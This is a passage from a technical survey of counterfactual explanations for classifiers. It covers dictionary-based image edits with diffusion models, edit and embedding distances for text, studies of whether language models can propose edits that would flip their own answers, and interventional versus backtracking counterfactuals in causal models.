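2. A dictionary of directions *v*<sub>1</sub>, *v*<sub>2</sub> and so on gives each image a coefficient *c*<sub>k</sub> for every direction.
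3. A single edit moves one coefficient to the highest or lowest value found in a set of validation images:

$$z' = z + (c'_k - c_k)\, v_k$$

4. A diffusion model turns *z*′ back into an image. It reuses a stored code from the original photograph, which preserves things like pose and layout.
5. The explained classifier processes the new image, which shows whether its output really changes.

The dictionary can come from three sources. With human labels, a formula finds the perpendicular directions whose coefficients best match the labels. Without labels, singular value decomposition finds the directions in which the activations vary most. On the artificial images of a small square, this recovered the brightness of the square and of the background but mixed the square's horizontal and vertical positions, because a direction of high variance need not match any attribute. The third source is a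 sparse autoencoder, which learns more directions than there are dimensions but uses only a few for each image. On pictures containing several three-digit numbers, switching off one of these directions removed exactly one number.

To decide whether to raise or lower a coefficient, DiDAE fits a linear score *P*(*z*) = *w*ᵀ*z* + *b* that imitates the classifier. Reaching the boundary of this score along direction *k* takes a step of

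$$\delta_k^{*} = -\frac{P(z)}{w^{\top} v_k}$$

Suppose the dictionary entries for the loan model are income and savings. The applicant is one point short, so the steps are 1 for income and 0.5 for savings. The weights can be worked out from these steps, but DiDAE uses the steps only to check whether an edit goes far enough. If the highest income in the data is £100,000 and the highest savings are £15,000, DiDAE's two counterfactuals are (10, 1) and (1, 1.5). Both are valid and easy to read, and the highest income or savings in the data determines the size of each change.

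### How the single edits performed

The table compares DiDAE with SCE and with DAE, an older diffusion autoencoder with only one direction for each classifier. Sparsity is the score defined above, as a percentage. The next column gives the share of images for which a counterfactual changed the output of both the classifier and a separately trained copy.

| Images | Method | Sparsity | Changed both outputs | Correction gain | Images per second |
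|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | DAE | 0% | 0% | 0% | 57.1 |
| | SCE | 84.0% | 92.1% | 90.6% | 0.02 |
| | DiDAE | 75.5% | 81.9% | 77.0% | 47.8 |
| Blond hair | DAE | 20.8% | 53.6% | 5.0% | 15.6 |
| | SCE | 29.5% | 96.5% | 23.4% | 0.02 |
| | DiDAE | 61.1% | 58.9% | 35.5% | 14.3 |
| Tissue slides | DAE | 16.4% | 41.8% | 12.5% | 1.07 |
| | SCE | 16.3% | 43.0% | 22.2% | 0.02 |
| | DiDAE | 31.5% | 58.3% | 35.0% | 0.35 |

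DiDAE is far faster than SCE because it needs no gradients and no search. SCE does better on Square, where the two features occupy separate parts of the image and SCE can restore one of them pixel by pixel. DiDAE's lead in correction gain on the tissue slides is uncertain, since its standard deviation over four runs was 10 points and SCE had only one run. DiDAE's sparsity score for blond hair is also inflated, because the oracle learned from the same labels as the dictionary and so measures change along much the same directions that DiDAE edits. Bender and colleagues point this out and say they found no independent network reliable enough to replace the oracle.

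The hair classifier also shows a limit of changing only one attribute. It relied about equally on hair colour and sex. When DiDAE darkened a woman's hair and left everything else alone, her sex still counted towards "blond", and Bender and colleagues describe the result as close to a coin toss. The cases where the prediction didn't change suggest that the classifier uses more than hair colour, but a report containing only valid counterfactuals would leave them out.

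A dictionary entry may also cover only part of an attribute. Bender and colleagues tried to repair a hair classifier built on CLIP's activations by deleting the unwanted direction and retraining. That removed 22.6% of its errors, while retraining on counterfactuals removed 70.6%. They think large networks spread an attribute over several redundant directions.

### Freight cars and railway tracks

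DiDAE can also search a large dictionary for the entries that matter to a classifier. Bender and colleagues tried this on their classifier for freight and passenger cars, which they trained on ordinary photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection. The dictionary came from a public sparse autoencoder and had 6,144 entries, most of them unrelated to railways.

People usually explore such a dictionary by looking for the entries with the highest activations. Here that leads to an entry named "trains", which is useless for explaining the decision because both classes are trains. The ranking procedure instead goes through four steps:

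1. Fit a linear imitation of the classifier that uses as few entries as possible, and keep those entries as candidates.
2. For each image and candidate, check whether the edit would change the imitation's output.
3. If so, generate the image and run the real classifier on it.
4. Encode the new image again and check that the intended coefficient moved in the intended direction.

An edit that passes every step is a verified flip. An entry named "bin" had the most verified flips, and its images showed that it changes the body of the car, which is legitimate evidence. Railway tracks came next with 40, followed by graffiti. Earlier researchers had found the graffiti shortcut but not the one involving tracks.

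Verifying the flips with the real classifier changed the ranking substantially. For a classifier that distinguished fireboats from lifeboats, an entry named "hertfordshire" changed the imitation's output 309 times, but only 4 of those flips passed verification. A water-jet entry fell from 444 flips to 92 and correctly ranked first, since Bender and colleagues had planted that shortcut. But they had used the same dictionary entry to select the training photographs, so the vocabulary was certain to contain it. The test shows that the ranking can find a shortcut that has an entry, but not what happens when a shortcut has no entry.

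The ranking depends on the data in the same way as distances scaled by spread. With the loan data above, raising income to £100,000 gets every refused applicant approved, while raising savings to £15,000 works only for those who earn at least £10,000. Income would rank first even though savings have twice the weight.

The edits often changed the composition of the whole scene, as in the view of empty track that the classifier labelled "freight car". Verification confirms only that one coefficient moved and doesn't rule out other changes. The flips therefore don't isolate the rails as the cause, and what the classifier had learned about tracks is less clear than the attribute's name suggests.

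To repair the classifier, the paper's first author looked at the images before and after each edit and marked which entries were spurious. Bender and colleagues then retrained the classifier with counterfactuals that changed the tracks entry, as in the correction-gain test. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, found this repair technique the most consistently effective of those they compared, though Bender helped invent it.

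One round of repair raised average accuracy from 96.4% to 97.2% across four groups (freight and passenger cars, each with and without tracks). This is weak evidence for a real shortcut. Before the repair, the classifier misclassified only 1 of 28 freight cars with tracks, and 1 of 17 passenger cars. Correcting the one freight car would raise the four-group average by about 0.9 points, so the entire improvement could come from one photograph. The fireboat repair is more convincing because accuracy rose from 93.4% to 98.1% on photographs without a water jet, where the shortcut should do harm, but only from 98.8% to 99.3% on photographs with one.

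### A concept layer inside the generator

Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, build the attributes into the generator. Their method, C-VCE, puts a layer adapted from concept bottleneck networks in the middle of a diffusion model. Those networks first predict named concepts and then compute their answer from those concepts. The user switches a concept such as "smiling" from 0 to 1, and the model removes noise from the image as if that concept were present. A mask confines the change to the regions that matter for the concept.

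On CelebA, C-VCE added smiles with about 31% less pixel change than a method that steers a diffusion model with an ordinary classifier's gradients. It succeeded for 97.9% of images, compared with 99.8% for the other method. But these images probably do not explain any classifier already in use, because the layer that predicts the concepts learns from human labels, together with the generator. An outside classifier checks whether the finished image has the requested attribute. In the paper's overview of the method, this classifier's gradients also supply the mask, so it can influence where the image changes, but the generator determines what appears there.

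Oueslati and colleagues used both methods to try to add beards to images of women, who almost never have them in CelebA. The outside classifier detected a beard in 74.8% of the older method's images and in 1.3% of C-VCE's, because C-VCE mostly left the faces unchanged. They present C-VCE's result as respecting the data, and the older method's images did contain visible flaws. But the outside classifier can evidently label a woman's face as bearded, and someone who used only C-VCE would not find this out.

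Another way C-VCE could help diagnose an existing classifier would be for the user to switch one concept in an image and run the classifier on the result. The user would have to check the new image for unrequested changes. When Oueslati and colleagues switched "male" on for women with long hair, the hair stayed long but the make-up disappeared, so a change in a classifier's output might have been due to the missing make-up.

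## Distance between texts, and language models that explain themselves

Text comes already divided into words, so nobody has to train an oracle to name what has changed. The most common distance between texts counts the changes. Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into another, usually divided by the length of the longer text:

$$d_{\text{edit}}(x, x') = \frac{\text{smallest number of edits}}{\max(|x|, |x'|)}$$

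Researchers can count in characters or in words. To compare meanings instead, they use an encoder to turn each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Texts with related content should get embeddings that point in similar directions, so the distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between them:

$$d_{\text{meaning}}(x, x') = 1 - \cos\big(e(x), e(x')\big)$$

A text's meaning can survive a complete rewrite or be reversed by a small edit. The table gives the distance, in words, between "The film was good" and each of three other sentences.

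| New sentence | Edits | Edit distance | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The film was not good | 1 | 0.2 | reversed |
| The film was bad | 1 | 0.25 | reversed |
| I really enjoyed that movie | 5 | 1 | almost the same |

For a classifier that recognises sentiment well, the nearest counterfactual by edit distance might just add "not". The nearest by a perfect measure of meaning would be the mildest change of opinion that crosses the classifier's boundary, perhaps "The film was all right". A reader might conclude from the first explanation that the classifier looks for one word, and from the second that it grades how favourable a review is.

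The effect of "not" also depends on where it is placed. Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022), in *EXSUM*, used a language model to negate film reviews, and a sentiment classifier still gave the same answer 69.6% of the time. In one review that called a film the "dumbest, sketchiest movie on record", the language model negated the description of the plot and left the insult unchanged. Other rewrites were not negations.

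### What encoders miss

Encoders measure meaning less well than the formula suggests. In *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems*, Anschütz, Lozano and Groh (2023) tested how sensitive similarity scores are to errors in a sentence. For all-mpnet-base-v2, a widely used encoder, the sensitivity was 0.98 to an unrelated sentence, 0.14 to a negation and 0.01 to a changed number. Retraining the encoder on negated and paraphrased sentences raised its sensitivity to negation from 0.14 to 0.65.

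*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) reports a similar result for another encoder. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" in a long sentence about grants gave a similarity of 0.96 to the original, while negating the sentence gave 0.98. The encoder therefore placed the opposite claim closer to the original than a near-paraphrase. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) attributes this kind of failure to measuring similarity mainly by topic. Adding "not" can therefore produce both a small edit distance and a small embedding distance, so a study that reports both has less independent evidence than it seems to.

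### Counterfactuals that should look wrong

Researchers usually want a counterfactual text to be similar to the original and plausible as writing. Zhou and colleagues argue that these properties help people understand an explanation. They also describe two classifiers for which a good counterfactual must lack one of these properties.

One classifier labels a text positive if it has at least ten words. For the input "Good food here", every valid counterfactual adds at least seven words, so its edit distance is at least 0.7. A rule that rejected counterfactuals with a distance above 0.5 would leave the classifier's label for this input without an explanation.

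Choosing the closest valid text is not enough either. "Good food here and the staff were friendly and quick" has exactly ten words, but it suggests that the classifier responds to praise. "Good food here la la la la la la la" is equally close and far less plausible, but it makes the role of length clearer. Zhou and colleagues add that texts longer than ten words would help a reader understand the "at least" in the rule.

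This case counts against edit distance more than against distance in meaning. "The food that they serve here is really very good" also has ten words and means almost the same as the original. A good measure of meaning would rank it as very close, which would show that the opinion doesn't need to change.

The other classifier learned from text without typos and often fails on text that contains them. Zhou and colleagues recommend counterfactuals with random typos. Searching for the most damaging typo would produce an adversarial example, which might reveal little about ordinary misspellings. A positive review with a misspelt word resembles neither the training data nor a negative review, so a plausibility requirement would exclude the inputs that expose the fault. Such a review is realistic compared with what users type, but researchers usually measure plausibility against a dataset.

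Neither a limit on distance nor a demand for plausibility can therefore be a general condition of faithfulness.

### Asking the model for the edit

A large language model can classify a text and then, at the user's request, propose an edit that would have changed its answer. Researchers call this a self-generated counterfactual explanation. Distance plays a role only through words such as "minimal" in the request and through the researchers' scoring, because no algorithm searches for the nearest input. An early test, *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024), found that whether the explanations were faithful depended heavily on the model and the dataset.

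In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) tested seven open models on six datasets. After one model correctly solved a word problem about a box of sweets, they asked it to revise the problem so that the answer would be 25. The correct answer to the revised problem was 22, and the model itself answered 26. On such word problems, most models produced valid counterfactuals less than 10% of the time. They did much better at reversing the sentiment of film reviews.

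A model's counterfactuals have to be checked in a new conversation. One Mistral model gave the intended answer to 53% of its counterfactuals about people's incomes in a new conversation, but to 99% when the conversation still contained its earlier answer and the request for an edit. Presumably the earlier text hinted at the intended answer.

On a set of decisions about people, the same Mistral model produced valid counterfactuals 84% of the time, with an average edit distance of 14%. A Llama model did so 90% of the time, with an average edit distance of 30%. Nobody knew how small the edits could have been, because finding the closest valid text would mean searching an enormous number of possible texts.

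### Three tasks with a known boundary

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, avoided this problem by describing small tables of data in words. Their three tasks were:

- whether a person earns more than $50,000, given age and education (1,920 combinations)
- whether a house costs more than $1.5 million, given its area, bedrooms, bathrooms and floors (1,600 combinations)
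- whether a patient has heart disease, given age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol (1,936 combinations).

Each model classified every combination, so the researchers could look up the true nearest counterfactual. The seven models were Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, two DeepSeek-R1 models, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o3.

They used Gower's distance, which for these data is the average change per feature as a fraction of that feature's range:

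$$d(z, z') = \frac{1}{p} \sum_{k=1}^{p} \frac{|z_k - z'_k|}{\max(z_k) - \min(z_k)}$$

Excess distance is the distance to the model's proposed counterfactual minus the distance to the nearest valid one. Suppose income and savings in the loan model both range from zero to £100,000. For the applicant at (1, 1), the nearest valid counterfactual has £5,000 more in savings and is at a distance of 0.025. A counterfactual with £100,000 of each would also be valid, but its distance is 0.9, so its excess distance is 0.875.

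The researchers first asked only for a revision that would change the answer. In separate conversations, they asked for the smallest such revision, explained Gower's distance, and said the result should fall just across the model's "internal decision boundary". The table averages their results over the seven models. The excess distance figures include only valid answers.

| Task | Valid, free request | Excess distance | Valid, minimal request | Excess distance |
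|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 97% | 0.13 | 36% | 0.02 |
| House prices | 96% | 0.36 | 20% | 0.03 |
| Heart disease | 98% | 0.36 | 27% | 0.02 |

The models found a nearest counterfactual 2.9% of the time on free requests and 14.9% of the time on minimal requests. The low excess distances in the last column are partly a selection effect, because the models tended to make very small edits, which worked when the original was already close to the boundary.

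Mayne and colleagues looked for simpler causes of the failures. Llama's boundary was stable enough to find, since 91.4% of its invalid answers on the income task stayed invalid under all 50 rewordings of the question. Some models could also do the arithmetic. When asked which of four houses was closest to another by Gower's distance, o3 was right every time and the DeepSeek models at least 98% of the time, but the other models only 58–72% of the time.

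The researchers then read 30 reasoning traces from the larger DeepSeek model. The traces covered what generally makes houses expensive but did not explicitly consider what the model itself would answer. Instructing the model to predict its own answer for at least five candidates raised validity only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

### Film reviews and inferences

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested ten Llama and Qwen models, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, on ordinary text. The models judged whether film reviews were positive and whether one statement followed from another. Each model then made a minimal edit intended to reverse its answer, and classified the edited text.

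The study reports the share of edits that reversed the answer, which it calls faithfulness although it measures only validity. It scores closeness as one minus the edit distance, and similarity of meaning with all-mpnet-base-v2. Another score uses passages that people had marked as evidence for the correct label:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\text{edits inside marked passages}}{\text{all edits}}$$

Larger models succeeded much more often. With a direct request, Qwen's success rate on film reviews rose from 17% for the smallest model to 94% for the largest, and Llama's rose from 3% to 82%. Overlap also rose with model size, but closeness changed much less.

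The overlap between the words a model edits and the words people consider relevant measures agreement with people rather than faithfulness. A high overlap can't show that the model relies on those words, and a correct explanation of a shortcut should have a low overlap.

In another version, the model first listed the words behind its answer and then changed only some of those. Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that this makes edits smaller and more human-like but less faithful. Compared with the direct request, however, it raised the success rate in 11 of the 20 combinations of model and task. The trade-off is consistent only among the three largest Qwen models:

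| Task | Qwen model | Reversed the answer | Closeness | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 14B | 81% → 74% | 0.81 → 0.82 | 0.40 → 0.45 |
| | 32B | 92% → 82% | 0.74 → 0.90 | 0.43 → 0.60 |
| | 72B | 94% → 83% | 0.78 → 0.89 | 0.54 → 0.60 |
| Inference | 14B | 84% → 84% | 0.75 → 0.80 | 0.47 → 0.53 |
| | 32B | 95% → 90% | 0.73 → 0.77 | 0.46 → 0.51 |
| | 72B | 94% → 92% | 0.77 → 0.78 | 0.49 → 0.51 |

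For these models, as in the 2025 study, smaller edits came with more failures. Both studies also give reason to check a fluent explanation against the model's behaviour. Their results seem to conflict on how often a request for a minimal edit works. Llama 3.3 70B succeeded 10–25% of the time on the tables, while the similar Llama 3.1 70B succeeded 82–87% of the time on text.

The tasks probably explain much of this gap. A house can grow by 500 square feet without changing the answer, but replacing a few words of praise with insults usually reverses a review. An example printed with Kalyvas and colleagues' prompts changes "The movie was dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience" to "The movie was engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising." This supposedly minimal change takes seven word edits, and the version restricted to listed words takes three, though one might have been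 enough. The study did not compute the nearest valid text, so its edits may be larger than necessary despite their high success rates.

### What an excessive answer shows

When o3 had to change a house's features so that it would predict a price above $1.5 million, it proposed the largest house available in 46% of cases, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. This counterfactual was valid, but anyone who knows that bigger houses cost more could have suggested it without knowing anything about o3. It is also the same for very different starting houses, so it reveals little about why o3 put a particular house below the threshold.

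A claim that a counterfactual is minimal is harder to get right by guessing, because it implies that the model gives the same answer for every closer input. In the loan example, it would mean that the model refuses every application within 0.025 of the original. Establishing this requires knowledge of the particular model or the ability to simulate it.

A diagnosis doesn't always need the boundary's exact position. If a model said that adding three floors would change its answer when one was enough, its explanation would still correctly identify the number of floors as something the model relies on. Mayne and colleagues' results are therefore strong evidence that these models could not locate their boundaries, but weaker evidence that they could not identify the features they used. The validity score is also the same for a proposal that falls one step short of the boundary and one that changes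 an irrelevant feature, as Mayne and colleagues partly acknowledge.

A later study with the same lead author tested the broader kind of knowledge. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave a second model one answer from the explained model and asked it to predict the answer to a similar case, with and without the explained model's own account of its reasons. The gain is

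$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

Across 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, self-explanations reduced prediction errors by between 11% and 37%. The researchers then replaced them with explanations from unrelated models that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the reduction fell from 35.9% to 31.7%, and it fell less for the other families. So self-explanations carried some information that the other models' explanations lacked, but the replacements provided about nine-tenths of the predictive value.

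Some explanations were worse than none for predicting what a model would do. In one traffic dilemma, staying on course would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 stayed on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the sexes were exchanged. Depending on the model that gave them, 5% to 15% of explanations led every predicting model to the wrong answer.

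### How much the distance decides

The most damaging result of the 2025 study is that when models were asked for minimal edits, their edits usually failed to change the answer. This result would hold under any distance, not just Gower's, because whether an edit changes the answer depends on the model. The wording of the request could matter, since it pushed the models towards small edits. However, none of the 20 rewordings of each request tested on Llama 3.3 70B gave answers that were both valid and minimal.

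The finding that free answers were excessive depends more on the choice of distance. One extra floor counts as much as 3,167 extra square feet under Gower's formula with the ranges the researchers chose. A model that added a floor when 1,000 extra square feet would have been enough would get an excess distance of 0.06, and a different range for area would change that score. The largest house is a safer example because it is excessive under any distance that grows as each feature moves away from its original value, provided that some smaller increase would also have worked.

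Mayne and colleagues repeated the test on Llama with three other distances, each scaled to a maximum of 1. The free answers had an average excess of 0.14 with L1 scaled by median absolute deviation, 0.10 with a scaled L2 and 0.58 with embeddings. All three show overshooting, but the sizes are hard to compare. The L2 formula adds squared changes without taking a square root, so moving every feature by a tenth of its range counts as only a hundredth of the maximum. The descriptions differed mainly in their numbers, and the embeddings came from all-mpnet-base-v2, which barely reacted to changed numbers in a test by Anschütz and colleagues.

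The choice of distance measure affects the conclusion more for free text. The largest Llama model's edited film reviews had an average similarity of 0.97 to the originals, even though most of them reversed the model's verdict. The similarity is high partly because changing a few words alters a long review very little, but an encoder that reacts weakly to negation would also give high scores to reversed opinions.

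### Edits supplied by someone else

Researchers can test a model's self-knowledge by choosing an edit to the prompt and asking the model whether that edit would change its answer, so the model doesn't have to find a nearest counterfactual. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) did this in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, then ran the models on both versions to check their predictions. In one case, inserting a misleading statement into a simple maths problem changed GPT-5.5's answer from 623 to 622 in nine of ten trials and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in all ten, but both models had predicted no change.

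Raw accuracy can be misleading in such tests. If only 5% of edits change a model's answer, always predicting "no change" is right 95% of the time. Zeng and colleagues therefore score improvement over a simple rule that ignores the particular example. By this measure, some smaller models among the 18 tested were better than stronger ones at judging whether an edit would change their answer.

Training on such questions improved the overall scores of three families of open models. Zeng and colleagues doubt that this gave the models special access to their own workings, because a model can also improve by learning general facts about how language models react to edits. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) tries to separate these possibilities by training a model on descriptions of its original behaviour and then checking whether its explanations better fit that behaviour or its behaviour after training.

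*Would this change your answer?* (2026) acknowledges that when someone already has an edit in mind, running the model on the edited text is more reliable than asking it to predict the result. The study therefore also trains models to give open-ended explanations, which might name a cause nobody had thought to test.

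## Distance in a causal model

Anyone who changes one feature of an input and reruns the model has to decide what happens to the features that depend on it. Under a raw distance, savings stay the same when income rises. A generator usually raises savings too, because the two are correlated in its training data. A structural causal model uses an equation to compute each feature from its causes, so savings change only if one of their causes does.

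Suppose loan applicants' finances follow two equations, in units of £10,000:

$$\text{income} = q \qquad\qquad \text{savings} = 0.5 \times \text{income} + u$$

The background factor *q* stands for whatever determines income, such as qualifications, and the background factor *u* for whatever affects savings apart from income, such as thrift. The applicant at (1, 1) has *q* = 1 and *u* = 0.5. With these equations, a distance can measure changes to causes instead of changes to features.

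### Forcing one feature to change

An interventional counterfactual sets a feature by force and lets the effects follow. The standard procedure, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, has three steps:

1. Work out the background factors from the applicant's actual features, which gives *q* = 1 and *u* = 0.5.
2. Replace the equation for the chosen feature with its new value.
3. Recompute everything that depends on that feature, using the same background factors.

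Forcing income up by £5,000 also raises savings by £2,500, because half of any extra income goes into savings. This moves the applicant to (1.5, 1.25), where the loan model's score is 4. Forcing savings up by £5,000 instead does not change income, because savings do not cause income in these equations. The applicant moves to (1, 1.5), and the score is again 4.

If the distance counts only the forced changes, these two counterfactuals are equally close. The L1 distance on the raw features would also count the £2,500 of savings, so it would put the first counterfactual further away. When only the forced changes count, the result still depends on the units, as it does with the raw distances.

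Karimi and colleagues argued for interventions as the basis for advice, because a change that an applicant makes to one feature can affect others. Fatemi, Sharifian and Yassaee (2025), in *A New Approach to Backtracking Counterfactual Explanations*, write Karimi and colleagues' search as

$$\underset{A}{\arg\min}\; \text{cost}(A; x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') = y', \quad x' = F_A\big(F^{-1}(x)\big)$$

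*A* is a set of forced changes. *F* turns background factors into features, *F*⁻¹ recovers the factors from the features, and *F*<sub>A</sub> is the same as *F* except that the forced features no longer follow their own equations.

Searching for the closest counterfactual in a causal model requires knowing every equation in the model, including which features cause which. The search also has to cover every subset of features that someone might force to new values, and the number of subsets doubles with each extra feature.

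### Changing the background instead

A backtracking counterfactual keeps both equations and changes *q* and *u*. If *q* rises by Δ*q* and *u* by Δ*u*, the loan model's score becomes 3 + 2Δ*q* + 2Δ*u*, so the applicant needs Δ*q* + Δ*u* = 0.5. The sum of squared changes is smallest when *q* and *u* each rise by 0.25. Income is then £12,500 and savings are 0.5 × 1.25 + 0.75 = 1.375, or £13,750.

| Search | What changes | New income | New savings |
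|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional, on income | income by force | £15,000 | £12,500 |
| Interventional, on savings | savings by force | £10,000 | £15,000 |
| Backtracking | *q* and *u* | £12,500 | £13,750 |

In von Kügelgen and colleagues' general version, the user supplies a probability for each possible new background given the actual one. The explanation is the set of features most likely to accompany the new output. A common choice is a probability that falls exponentially with a distance between backgrounds. The search is then for the nearest background that changes the output.

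They recommend interventions for advice and backtracking for understanding, diagnosing or contesting an outcome. One of their reasons is that backtracking never breaks an equation, so it keeps the counterfactual close to real data. Another comes from psychology experiments, which suggest that people are more likely to backtrack when asked what would have caused an imagined event, and that most do not when asked about its effects.

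They also prove that backtracking requires less causal knowledge. Suppose *q* raises income and savings separately, so that savings = 0.5 × *q* + *u* and income has no effect on savings. Every applicant has the same income and savings as before, and backtracking gives the same answer. But forcing income up by £5,000 now leaves savings at £10,000 and the score at 3.5, so the applicant would need the full £10,000 increase in income. An interventional search therefore requires knowing which of the two causal models is correct, and data on past applicants cannot show this.

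The user still has to choose how to compare a change in *q* with a change in *u*. Suppose *q* has a standard deviation of £10,000 and *u* of £1,000, and the search divides each squared change by that factor's variance. The nearest approved applicant then has an income of £14,950 and savings of £12,525. The autoencoder search found almost the same applicant when every applicant lay exactly on the line.

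For linear equations with independent background factors, this scaled distance equals the Mahalanobis distance, which can be computed without causal knowledge. The answer would therefore be the same if savings caused income. The causal model adds something to a backtracking distance only if the equations are non-linear, or if the search treats the background factors differently, for instance by changing as few of them as possible.

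### A lender that ignores income

Suppose another lender computes 2 × savings and approves at a score of 3. The applicant scores 2. If people save half of any extra income, an intervention that raises the applicant's income by £10,000 also raises savings to £15,000 and the score to 3, so the lender approves. "With £10,000 more income, you would have got the loan" is therefore true of this lender. But the lender's model doesn't use income, so the explanation would mislead someone who wanted to know what the model relies on.

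An interventional search would avoid this mistake here, because forcing savings up by £5,000 is half the distance of the forced change in income. But it would make the mistake if the distance weighted a pound of savings more than twice as heavily as a pound of income, as it might if the applicant found saving very hard.

Backtracking changes income in either case, unless the user rules that out. The smallest squared change raises *q* by 0.2 and *u* by 0.4, which gives an income of £12,000 and savings of £15,000. If we reset income to £10,000 and keep savings at £15,000, the lender still approves, so approval doesn't require the higher income. Backtracking raises income because that is one way the applicant could have ended up with more savings.

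In causal research, a feature's total effect includes everything that follows from changing it, while its direct effect is the effect of changing it with all other features held fixed. The table gives both effects for an extra £10,000 of income. The third lender rewards people who save more than is usual for their income.

| Lender's score | Total effect on the score | Direct effect on the score |
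|---|---|---|
| income + 2 × savings | +2 | +1 |
| 2 × savings | +1 | 0 |
| savings − 0.5 × income | 0 | −0.5 |

A total effect can therefore suggest that a model relies on a feature it does not use, and it can hide reliance on a feature the model does use. For the third lender, the extra savings exactly cancel the penalty for higher income, so setting income to any value never changes the decision, even though the formula contains income.

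Backtracking does better for the third lender, finding the explanation that the autoencoder search missed. That lender's score is *u*, so the search leaves income unchanged and raises *u* from 0.5 to 0.6, which adds £1,000 of savings.

### The world's equations and the model's own

The equation for savings describes applicants. The lender's program contains no such equation, because it receives income and savings as separate inputs. But the program has its own causal structure, in which the inputs determine intermediate values and these determine the score. Anyone with the program can read its equations exactly, change an intermediate value directly and observe the effect, but they have to assume or estimate the equations for applicants.

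Intervening on the program shows how it computes a score, but the effect of intervening on an applicant's income also depends on how people save.

von Kügelgen and colleagues point out that the search of Wachter and colleagues neither backtracks nor lets the effects of a change follow, because it holds the remaining features fixed. They report criticism of it from both directions: some researchers object that it isn't interventional, and others that it ignores the causal laws. For the loan model, however, it amounts to an intervention on every input at once, which is a poor basis for advising the applicant but isolates the model.

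The recommendation to use backtracking for diagnosis makes sense if the aim is to diagnose the outcome. A full explanation of why this applicant was refused might include why their savings were low, but that part of the explanation describes the applicant, not what the model relies on.

### Backtracking with neural networks

For images, nobody can write the equations by hand. Kladny, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations*, train a separate generative network for each equation. Their method, DeepBC, recovers the background factors by running these networks backwards. It then minimises

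$$\sum_i d_i(u'_i, u_i)$$

over new factors *u*′, subject to the chosen variables taking their requested values. The user must supply the causal graph, which records what causes what. The method also assumes that the variables have no hidden common causes and that each network is invertible, at least approximately, so that the factors can be recovered.

One test used images of handwritten digits in which thicker strokes cause greater brightness. To make a digit brighter, DeepBC also made its strokes thicker. An interventional method changed only the brightness and produced thin, bright digits unlike those in the data. The two methods agreed when the goal was a thicker digit, because thickness has no cause in the graph other than its own background factor.

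The agreement between distances depends on having the right causal graph. With the correct graph, in which thickness causes brightness, DeepBC gave the same answer to a request for a thicker digit whichever distance it used. When Kladny and colleagues reversed that causal direction, the answer varied with the distance.

They also asked what would have been different if an elderly woman in a photograph had had a beard. A version of DeepBC that limits how many background factors change altered her gender, kept her age, and made her balder, because the causal graph includes effects of age and gender on baldness. A comparison method that counted changes to the attributes themselves also altered her gender but left her baldness unchanged. That method would have counted the extra baldness as another change, whereas in DeepBC it adds nothing to the distance because it follows from the change in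 gender.

Neither answer explains a classifier that detects beards. Kladny and colleagues say that DeepBC is meant to explain the true variables, not a model's predictions. A user can add a classifier to the causal model as an equation that computes its prediction from the image. If the image is the only other variable, the method reduces to a search in the latent space of an ordinary generator.

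*Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers* (Dash, Balasubramanian and Sharma, 2020) applies a causal graph to an existing classifier. It assumes a known graph over attributes, such as one in which youth affects grey hair, and estimates the graph's equations from data. The method forces an attribute to change, updates everything downstream in the graph and generates a new face. When tested on these faces, a classifier that predicts whether people find a face attractive was biased with respect to pale skin but not wearing a necklace.

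Dash and colleagues argue that a realistic test has to include downstream changes. For example, a person's age can affect the relative size of their organs, so a scan showing a different age with the same organs might be impossible. This is a good reason to let the organs change when studying how a classifier treats older patients. But if the classifier's output then changes, we would need a further test to find out whether it responded to the organs or to some other sign of age.

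### Mixing and restricting the distances

Fatemi and colleagues combine the raw and backtracking distances in a method called BRACE, which minimises

$$d_X(x, x') + \lambda\, d_U(u, u')$$

subject to the new output. The first term compares features and the second compares background factors. With λ = 0 this is the search of Wachter and colleagues, and as λ grows it approaches DeepBC. Fatemi and colleagues use L1 for the features and L2 for the background factors. With those choices and the unscaled loan model, the applicant's counterfactual changes as follows:

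| λ | Change in income | Change in savings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | +£5,000 |
| 1 | +£1,555 | +£4,222 |
| very large | +£2,500 | +£3,750 |

The lender's formula is the same in every row, and λ determines how far the explanation reflects the way applicants' finances arise.

Fatemi and colleagues also proved that if *F* is invertible, every interventional counterfactual is a possible backtracking counterfactual, because some new set of background factors would produce the same features. For the loan applicant, forcing savings up by £5,000 gives the same result as raising *u* by 0.5. The two approaches can therefore have the same candidates and differ only in which candidate counts as nearest.

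A test of BRACE used a simple credit-risk classifier whose inputs were gender, age, loan amount and repayment period. In the causal graph, gender and age affect the loan amount, which affects the repayment period. One woman aged 24 had asked to borrow $4,308 over 48 months, and the model classified her as high-risk.

| Method | Age | Loan | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | 24 | $4,308 | 32.8 |
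| Karimi and colleagues | 24 | $4,308 | 32.8 |
| BRACE, λ = 1 | 24 | $4,087 | 33.0 |
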